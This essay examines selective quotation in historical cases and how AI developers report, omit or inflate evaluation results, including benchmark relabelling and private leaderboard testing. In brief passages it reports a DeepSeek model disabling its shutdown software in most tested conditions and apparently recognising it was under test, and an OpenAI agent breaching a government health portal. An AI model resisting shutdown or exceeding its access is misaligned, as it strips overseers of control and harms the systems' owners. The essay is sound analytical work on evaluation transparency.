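Robert Hanyok was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2001 he examined the agency's records of that night for an internal article, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which the NSA released in 2005. He concluded that there was no second attack and that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night trying to salvage two boats damaged on 2 August.

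The NSA had based its official version on 15 intelligence reports, while Hanyok found 122 that were relevant. He estimated that the agency had kept nearly 90% of the available material out of its summaries, including the messages about the salvage. Some of the material it included differed from the translations made by a US Navy listening station in the Philippines.

| Navy station's translation | NSA's version |
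|---|---|
| two separate messages | one message, apparently a report on the battle |
| "sacrificed two comrades" | "sacrificed two ships" |
| "When ((you)) meet the enemy", part of an order to prepare | "Khoai had met the enemy", as if the fight had happened |

The first two rows concern the translation that Johnson's officials treated as their best proof. Hanyok thinks the two comrades were probably casualties of 2 August. The timing also counts against the NSA's reading. The message was ready to send about an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Writing it, encrypting it and passing it to naval headquarters took time, so its author probably wrote it before the shooting or just as it began. The third row, from Hanyok's *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006), concerns a different message, where a change of tense turned an instruction about a future clash into evidence of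 a past one.

Johnson approved the strikes about half an hour before the NSA issued the translation, so it didn't prompt his decision. But the destroyers' commander had by then reported doubts about the attack, and the translation helped officials dismiss those doubts before the planes took off.

Many other historians agree with Hanyok that there was no attack. His second conclusion, that people at the NSA presented the intelligence to support the Navy's claim, is more controversial. Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, disputed it in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). One issue is why the Vietnamese text behind the crucial translation is missing. Giles suggested that the agency had destroyed it under its normal rules. Hanyok replied that the missing items were numbered reports and their attachments, which the agency normally kept, and that comparable items from the same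 days had survived.

Hanyok does not allege that anyone conspired or invented evidence. Fewer than ten people staffed the NSA's crisis centre, working shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were barely out of language school. Exhaustion could explain a bad translation, but it is a weaker explanation for how the analysts treated the salvage reports. They acknowledged that later messages seemed to rule out the boats they had first suspected, then suggested, without evidence, that boats from another base had made the attack. By Hanyok's calculation, those boats would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles per hour, 58% faster than their top speed.

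### The White House transcripts

In April 1974, investigators were demanding President Nixon's secret recordings of his conversations about the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. Nixon instead published more than 1,200 pages of transcripts. The House Judiciary Committee, which was considering whether to impeach him, already had some of the tapes and made its own transcripts with better equipment. In July it published a comparison of the two versions of eight conversations.

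On 22 March 1973, Nixon summarized the advice of John Mitchell, his former attorney general. According to the White House transcript, Mitchell wanted flexibility "in order to get off the cover-up line". The House Judiciary Committee heard "in order to get on with the cover-up plan". The two versions have opposite meanings, but the recordings were often poor, and a typist could have confused the phrases by accident.

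The White House transcript also left out a later passage of the same conversation, an omission that poor sound can't explain. In the committee's transcript of that passage, Nixon says "I want you all to stonewall it" and tells his aides to plead the Fifth Amendment if that would save the plan. But quoting that line alone would also be misleading, because Nixon went on to say that he would prefer "the other way", meaning that his aides should testify.

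A transcript is one person's interpretation of a recording, so comparing two transcripts can only show where they disagree. Someone then has to listen to the recording at those points, preferably without knowing which wording would help which side.

### The BBC's edit of Trump's speech

In October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast a documentary called "Trump: A Second Chance?" It included a short clip from the speech Donald Trump gave on 6 January 2021, before his supporters stormed the Capitol.

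In the speech, Trump told the crowd that they would walk down to the Capitol, where "we're going to cheer on our brave senators and congressmen and women". He soon added that they would make their voices heard "peacefully and patriotically". Much later he said "we fight like hell". The programme cut directly from the line about walking to the Capitol to the line about fighting, so that he appeared to say them together. According to CBS News' *Trump files $10B defamation lawsuit against the BBC*, Trump's lawyers said the two passages were 55 minutes apart.

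A leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC on editorial standards, brought the edit to public attention in November 2025. Prescott also complained that the programme followed the clip with footage of men marching on the Capitol, filmed before Trump began to speak. Viewers would naturally assume that the men were responding to him.

The BBC said it had shortened the speech to convey Trump's message and how his supporters had received it. It accepted that the edit gave the false impression that Trump had directly called for violence, and apologised, but said it had not meant to mislead. Its director-general and its head of news resigned. Trump sued the BBC in Florida that December.

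The case is still undecided. On 10 November 2026, Judge Jeffrey Kuntz allowed the defamation claim to proceed and dismissed a second claim under a Florida trade law. He did not rule on whether the BBC had defamed Trump, but he wrote that the edit was "not trimming around the edges but creating something different", according to WOKV's *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed*. On 1 December the BBC answered that the clip's implications "are true or substantially true", Raw Story's *BBC reverses course against Trump with bold claim in huge court battle* (2026) reports. Delo's *BBC v novi ofenzivi proti Trumpu* reports that part of the BBC's argument is that the speech helped incite the violence, as a congressional investigation had found. IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Huge Victory' Over the BBC Comes With a Catch* gives 22 January 2027 as the deadline for Trump to testify under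 oath and 3 May as the trial date.

The BBC's new defence may succeed in law, where a statement can be close enough to the truth to escape liability, but it doesn't make the quotation accurate. Whether the speech encouraged the riot depends on the whole speech and its effects, and viewers could judge that for themselves only if they heard what Trump had said. The Munich court made the same point about Eisner. The BBC could have avoided the problem with a visible break between the two passages, though viewers would still have missed the call for peaceful protest.

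### How Evans checked Irving's footnotes

Most readers of a history book never see the documents it cites. The British writer David Irving used many German documents in his books about Hitler, and for years even some of his critics admired his research. In 1993 the American historian Deborah Lipstadt called him a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence. He sued her and her publisher, Penguin, for libel in London. The defence hired the historian Richard Evans, who worked with two assistants for about two years to trace Irving's claims back to their sources.

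Evans started from a footnote, found the document and read all of it, including the parts Irving hadn't quoted. In *Hitler's War* (1977), Irving wrote that on 30 November 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had to telephone an order from Hitler's headquarters that Jews "were not to be liquidated". In his phone log, Himmler noted a single transport of Jews from Berlin, followed by "no liquidation". He did not mention Hitler there, and according to the surviving records, the two men met that day after the call. The SS had shot the people on the train before the call was made.

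Irving found further support in the next day's entry, which he quoted to show that Jews were "to stay where they are". The original entry was about SS administrators, who "have to stay". Irving had read *haben* (have) as *Juden* (Jews). He called this an honest misreading of difficult handwriting, and taken by itself it could have been.

A document's date and provenance matter as much as its wording. Irving took his death toll for the 1945 bombing of Dresden from a typed copy of a police order, which gave 202,040 dead and an expected total of 250,000. He presented Max Funfack, a Dresden doctor, as someone who could vouch for the figures, but Funfack had told him in a letter that he knew them only at third hand. A better copy, found later, gave 20,204 dead and an expected total of 25,000. Somebody had added a zero to each number. Comparing the copies exposed the forgery, but the weak provenance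 should have made Irving suspicious from the start.

Finally, Evans asked whether Irving's errors all favoured Hitler. A careless historian should make some mistakes that make Hitler look better and some that make him look worse. If each of ten independent errors is equally likely to do either, the chance that all ten make him look better is 1 in 1,024. Mr Justice Gray, who decided the case for Lipstadt in April 2000, used the same reasoning. He found that Irving's errors all tended to exonerate Hitler and wrote that, had they been genuine mistakes, "one would not expect to find this consistency".

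This test works only if the checker looks equally hard for errors in both directions. Irving complained that Evans was hostile, and the defence was paying Evans. Evans reduced the risk of bias by examining the documents that Irving had put forward as his best evidence that Hitler tried to protect Jews. Evidence chosen by an opponent is harder for a critic to rig than a list of the worst mistakes the critic can find.

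One error in Eisner's extracts makes Austria look more peaceful. Schoen had reported that Austria was delaying its ultimatum so as *not* (*nicht*) to make it easier for France and Russia to agree on countermeasures. Eisner's text has *mit* (with) instead of *nicht*, so Austria appears to be waiting in order to reach an understanding with them. Since this didn't help Eisner's case, it was almost certainly a slip. The court's list of his changes omits it. A fair count should include it, although it hardly offsets his cuts about keeping the war local.

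Errors that all favor the same conclusion are evidence of bias but not necessarily of dishonesty. All three changes in the Tonkin translations made an attack seem more likely, but tired analysts who already believed in the attack could have made them without intending to deceive anyone. The case against Irving was stronger because he published the Dresden figures after learning from Funfack's letter that the doctor could not vouch for them.

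## What AI developers publish and leave out

Readers of a system card rarely have run logs to consult, whereas Richard Evans could follow Irving's footnotes to an archive and read the documents there. Most researchers who study AI developers' reporting therefore work from public documents alone. They list the facts a reader would need and count how often developers supply them.

### A hundred thousand published scores

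Reuel and colleagues made the largest count, applying their reporting format, Evaluation Cards, to 101,955 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). They took the results from evaluation software, leaderboards and contributors.

Each entry in the results covered one model, one benchmark and one way of scoring. An entry passed the reproducibility check only if it included every basic setting. For ordinary tests, these were the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. Tests of agents also needed details such as the harness and the limits on each run. Of 50,461 entries, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these settings.

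The figure would be high even under a looser rule. The answer length was missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%, so at least 89.5% lacked both. But some developers may have stated a setting in a document that the team's software didn't read. This is an even bigger problem for the team's finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. Much of that information was supposed to come from separate benchmark descriptions, and the team had matching ones for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

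Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. In these cases, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. That party was often an independent leaderboard rather than the model's developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones.

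When different organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). The threshold does not account for chance. Suppose it means five percentage points, and two organisations independently draw 200 tasks each to test a model that passes half of all such tasks. Their scores would differ by more than five points about 32% of the time, but only about 2.5% of the time with 1,000 tasks each. Chance could therefore explain many disagreements on short tests but few on long ones. Different settings could explain the rest, but readers can't check this when the settings are unpublished.

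### Three reports on chemical and biological risks

Missing details matter more when a developer uses a score to argue that a model is safe. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked how each report described its chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a reporting checklist they had helped to write.

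For most tests, two analysts separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then discussed the disagreements, voted on the few they couldn't resolve, and sent their conclusions to the companies for comment.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each met, fully or partly, by at least one report, but no company came close to meeting that many on a single test. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. No company gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion.

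The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the organisation SecureBio, is an example of how much a missing explanation can matter. It measures how well models solve problems in laboratory work. Testers can ask the model to pick one correct answer or to find all the correct answers, which is harder.

| Format | OpenAI's o1 | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
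| Find all the correct answers (SecureBio's later test) | 35% | 44% |

Anyone who read only OpenAI's report would think o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI said which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only afterwards, so this isn't evidence of concealment. But OpenAI didn't warn readers that the easier format might be unable to show an improvement.

Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so they probably give too favourable a picture of the industry at the time. Like COMPare's count of switched outcomes, their count has the weakness of treating all omissions equally, so a missing sample question counts as much as a missing account of elicitation. STREAM came out after all three reports, so the companies couldn't have followed it.

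### When developers stop reporting a subject

A developer can also leave out a whole subject. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports developers issued with their models and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The study covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the labour of content moderators. For each subject, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62.

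These averages exaggerate the difference. The team found the outside studies by searching for the seven subjects, so a study that didn't cover bias couldn't lower the outsiders' score for bias, whereas a developer's report that didn't cover it scored zero. Comparing one developer's reports over time is more informative. Meta scored 3 on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, then 1 for Llama 3, 0 for Llama 3.2 and 3.3, and 1 for Llama 4. The early reports show that Meta knew how to report on bias, but we can't tell from the later ones whether it stopped testing for bias or only stopped publishing the results.

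The team also interviewed developers. One said of environmental impact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said bias wasn't a priority and, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The interviews were anonymous and too few to show how common these motives are, but they show that some omissions are deliberate.

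### The count of Chinese safety results

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looked for published safety results for all 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, it found specific results for 31 models (3.6%), only nine of which (1.1% of the total) had results by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

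Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how researchers counted published safety test results. They searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding on subjects such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. They didn't count general statements that a company had tested a model, and they didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

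This last rule strongly affects the percentage. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes safety results only for the largest, SemiAnalysis counts one release out of eight. A company that released only the largest would score one out of one for the same testing. The rule is reasonable because a smaller version may behave differently, but it makes 3.6% a poor measure of how many *major* models have published results. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages because they name and divide their versions differently.

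SemiAnalysis also warned that failing to find a result doesn't prove that nobody tested the model. DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. Results may also appear in places SemiAnalysis didn't search. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme in which a government-affiliated Chinese institute planned to test companies' models, issue certificates and publicise the results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so we can't use its count to work out how much less Chinese developers disclose.

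### Twenty-seven private models on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders can occasionally see tests whose results a developer never publishes. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

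A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined several datasets covering two million of these contests, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site themselves, including models' answers about their own identity. They found that some companies could test several unreleased models at once without having to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private models from Google and 27 from Meta, just before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. The count could have missed some models, and models can be wrong about who made them.

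The team then tried private testing themselves. They submitted the same model twice, without telling the organisers that the two entries were identical. One entry scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between identical models is well within the margin of error of about 21 points either way, so a company that publishes the higher score gains a few places by luck. The margin implies a standard error of about 11 points. If Meta's 27 models had been equally good and measured this precisely, the highest-scoring one would have scored about 21 points too high on average. It would then appear to win 53% of votes against an equally good model, instead of 50%.

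Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of choosing the best of many models. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 models in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 models in their main text. Testing more models from the same family can't reduce the expected best score, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Some of the gain would also be genuine, because the simulated models differed in true quality.

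The organisers, LMArena, made the same objection in a public reply. They compared the simulation to calling it unfair that Stephen Curry has the best three-point percentage in basketball, because he comes from the same pool of players as everyone else. They also said that:

- any provider could submit more models, so nobody was being treated unfairly
- they had announced their policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024
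- they published a score only for the model a company released
- publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense, because visitors couldn't try them

The third point would be a good answer if the published score counted only votes cast after the company chose the model. If the score also counts the votes that led to that choice, it includes the good luck in those votes. The fourth point isn't a good reason to withhold the number of private models, because readers need that number to judge how much luck to allow for.

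Private testing also gives a company more data, because it sees the requests that visitors send to each of its models. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. They also found that the organisers had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though they officially listed only 47 as retired.

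The lead researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after asking the organisers why one of those models appeared so rarely. They disclosed this and said that Cohere's private models in the data were part of their experiment. Their conflict of interest is a good reason to check their estimates, but it can't explain why two identical models got different scores.

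### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 for one of the models, Maverick, which put it in second place. Meta said in small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it hadn't released. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to voters. The released version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard.

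This is relabelling, as when the invented company used the preview of Alder to advertise the release version. Meta's note made the claim literally true, but most people who saw the score would have assumed they could download the model that earned it. According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle blamed other people's trouble replicating the results on differences between cloud services. Those differences could explain why one model performed unevenly, but not why Meta advertised another model's score.

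In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun had worked in Meta's research laboratory, not in the group that built Llama 4, and he was leaving to start a rival business. His remark is consistent with what was already known about Chatbot Arena. It also suggests that Meta did the same on other tests, but he didn't say which.

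*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites Llama 4 as a case of admitted manipulation, although the admission came from LeCun, not Meta. It also discusses FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the set, and both organisations kept this secret until OpenAI announced o3's results on it in December 2024. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. An undisclosed payment isn't evidence that o3 trained on them, so Branford and Kraft go too far in saying that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But readers would have wanted to know that the company with the best score had paid for the test.

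### Do the results support the conclusion?

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, argued that their evaluation reports mostly don't support their claims. A company would say that its model lacked some dangerous capability and then publish scores that looked high. It usually didn't explain why those scores fit its conclusion or what scores would have changed it. He also argued that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were, and that companies gave outsiders too little information to judge by how much.

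Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests but compared them only with those of its earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and roughly level on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of these. OpenAI's o3 also matched or beat experts on several biological tests, but OpenAI concluded that it was still below the company's threshold for high risk.

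These scores don't show that either model was dangerous. Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than guiding a beginner through it, so a model could beat experts on a written test and still be of little practical help to a terrorist. But if high scores don't show that a model is dangerous, the test is useful only when scores are low, which these weren't. The companies must therefore have based their conclusions on other evidence or on judgment, and Stein-Perlman complained that they hadn't explained which.

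Developers say in their own documents that no single test is decisive and that they weigh all the evidence. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. Developers also withhold some details that could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues accept that rigid rules may be unwise while the science is so young. They suggest that companies publish examples of results that would change their conclusions, without promising to be bound by them. For sensitive details, they suggest that a company show everything to an independent reviewer, who can then say publicly whether the testing was sound.

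OpenAI and Anthropic also changed some of their conclusions in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. This answers part of Stein-Perlman's objection, because a company that treats a model as dangerous has to show that its safeguards work, rather than prove that the model is harmless.

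### Before and after safeguards

A company that publishes only results with safeguards on can make two models look equally safe when one is much more dangerous without them. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and using separate software to block them. Suppose two models each give useful help with 1% of a set of dangerous requests when their safeguards are on. With the safeguards off, the first helps with 60% and the second with 2%. The first model is safe only while its safeguards work, and an attacker who got round them would get much more help from it than from the second.

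Publishing only the results obtained without safeguards would also mislead readers, by making the first model look far more dangerous to the public than it is. Readers need both figures, from the same test and the same version of the model, to see how much the safeguards achieve. A score with the safeguards on is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model may have refused questions it could have answered well. STREAM therefore asks developers to state which safeguards were active during each test.

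Results from tests run without safeguards are especially important for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Users can run such a model without the developer's blocking software and can often train it not to refuse.

The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, warned a DeepSeek model that it was about to be shut down. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A critic could accurately quote only the first figure, and DeepSeek only the second. Both figures may also differ from what would happen in normal use, because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

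### Six incidents and no total

In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of incidents involving its own models. It acknowledged that these were individual cases without a denominator, so readers can't use them to estimate how often such incidents happen.

The reports are still useful because a detailed account can help other developers prevent the same failure. But readers can't use the six cases to judge whether OpenAI's models are getting safer, or are safer than those of a company that has published two cases or none. A longer list may be a sign of better monitoring, since a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents.

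OpenAI would also have to choose a denominator. The number of runs alone would be a poor one, since one run may last a minute and another several days. Hours of operation or the number of actions taken might be better. The company could also say how it searched for incidents and how many it found but did not publish.

Outsiders can partly check a company's list of incidents by seeing whether it includes those that came to light in other ways. According to the Indian Express, for example, Australia disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If a company's list often omitted incidents that victims had made public, readers would have reason to doubt that it was complete. But this check can't find incidents that the victims never noticed.

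### Results that left no public trace

Document audits are good at finding missing details about published tests, but they can't find a test that has no public record. Suppose Alder's developer carried out eight runs and described only the three successful ones, but gave the exact version, token budget, harness and full transcripts for those three. The developer could do well on almost any checklist. STREAM covers the number of runs carried out, but the developer could report three, and an auditor couldn't tell that there had been eight.

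Chan and colleagues could find missing outcomes in the Copenhagen trials because they had the protocols. AI evaluations rarely have a public equivalent. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a plan registered in advance, and Reuel and colleagues report that this field was filled in for 0.0% of benchmarks.

Earlier reports can partly make up for this. If a developer published a test result for one model but not for its successor, an auditor can ask what happened to the test, as with Meta's results on bias. But this works only for tests the developer has reported at least once. If a company tries a new test, dislikes the result and never mentions it, an auditor has no earlier report to compare against.

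Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 private models only because Meta had tested them on a public website, where visitors voted on their answers. If Meta had tested them on its own computers, the only evidence would have been in the company's run logs.

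## Published AI scores compared with independent reruns

Outsiders who can't read a developer's run log can often rerun the test on the same model and compare their score with the published one. If the scores agree, the published one probably wasn't a mistake or a very lucky run. If they disagree, the developer may have inflated its score, or the two testers may have used different settings.

### What a rerun has to match

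A rerun is a fair test of a published score only if it uses the same model version, harness, prompt, compute, task set and scoring rule as the original. Matching all of these is hard even for a simple test like GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, looked at four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts and three different default temperatures. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for one open-weight model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain.

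Other mismatches are easier to miss. OpenAI tested o3 on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, because of technical trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have solved between 67% and 71% of all 500. In Epoch AI's runs, three older models scored only 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often failed to put their answers in the required format. Epoch also found that one hosting company wasn't receiving the setting for how hard a model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

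Reuel and colleagues found that published results seldom include all the settings testers would need to match in a rerun. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Chance would rarely produce a gap of even four points on a test of 500 problems, so the settings must have differed, but readers can't tell which ones.

### Eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

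Epoch AI also compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs, taking the best model from each of eight developers for which it had a result.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
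| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference between the published and rerun scores by its standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would have been significant at the 5% level, but none went beyond 1. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation seems to be rare. Even Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick did not differ significantly from the rerun, although the company had used a different version of the model on Chatbot Arena.

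The test could only have caught large exaggerations. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, a difference must reach about 5.3 points to be significant, so the test would miss a 3-point inflation about 80% of the time. Seven models had scores published by their developers (Mistral's came from a third party). For six of the seven, the published score was higher than the rerun score, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. Seven coin tosses would give at least six heads about 6% of the time, so this is at most a hint of slight inflation.

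Comparing the developers' and Epoch's answers question by question would reveal smaller gaps than comparing their average scores, but it would require the developers' logs. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which should reduce the chance variation in the average to less than a point. Most of its standard error therefore comes from uncertainty about whether another 198 questions would have been easier or harder. A question-by-question comparison would remove that uncertainty because the developers and Epoch used the same questions.

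Some evidence suggests that Epoch's comparison missed some gaps. *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, reports that Gemini models scored 3 to 4 points below Google's figures, both in the user's own runs and in those of the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it averaged 55% in Epoch's 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. That difference would have been highly significant, but it isn't in the table because Epoch included only one model per developer, and Anthropic's was Opus 4.1. Epoch blames the settings, but says it can't identify which one when testers don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

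Developers also have little to gain from exaggerating their scores on this test. Epoch AI now calls it clearly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Agreement between published and rerun scores on a short multiple-choice test is weak evidence about the reliability of published scores for agents, because testing agents involves choosing many more settings.

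### How much the harness matters

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a test of coding agents, with a standard harness (also called a scaffold) and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The paper also cites a comparison on a smaller test in which changing the harness moved a single model's score by nearly 48 points.

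Some of these differences may be due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test varied by up to 26.7 points when only the harness setting changed. But in the same study, repeating one Claude Sonnet 4.6 test with identical settings gave 86.7% instead of 73.3%. Since identical tests can differ by 13 points, we can't attribute the full 26.7 points to the harness.

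*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) is more reassuring. It estimated that, on average across many benchmarks, the best and worst models differ by 45 points and the best and worst harnesses by only 9. Averages can hide large effects, since a harness that helps one model by 10 points and hurts another by 10 would show no average effect. Still, the result suggests that a good harness won't usually make a weak model look like a leading one. Harnesses are more likely to change the ranking when models score close together, because a 9-point harness effect can easily reverse a 3-point lead.

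Developers often compare their models with rivals' models without running them all on a common harness. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. They reran the rival models under the same conditions in only eight. Only eight reports included any third-party evaluation.

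### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested the released model and got about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, dates Epoch's results to 18 April.

OpenAI's figure was meant to show the most the model could do. Its research chief, Mark Chen, had said that it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 could use a lot of computing power on each problem. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* also notes that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI had used a better harness, more compute or a different set of problems. Epoch ran 290 problems, while an earlier version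 of FrontierMath had 180.

The change in problems can't explain the whole gap if the larger set included all of the smaller one. The released o3 solved about 29 of the 290 problems. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, it would have scored only 16% on them.

The model had also changed: Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said that every released version used less compute, and it relabelled its old results "o3-preview". The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did much worse than the preview in the foundation's retest. The 25% was probably a genuine result from a system that customers never got.

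Epoch AI wasn't a fully independent tester, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission even to disclose the funding. This arrangement gave Epoch a reason to favor OpenAI, but it still published a result that embarrassed the company.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions. Models get higher scores for solving them in fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model has to choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

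| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI presented the 99.9% score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and explained in a footnote that its harness settings better match real use. It had made the full argument five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the same game again. Fixing both problems raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

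ARC Prize published both figures but compares models with the Standard harness, because that harness is the same for every company. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

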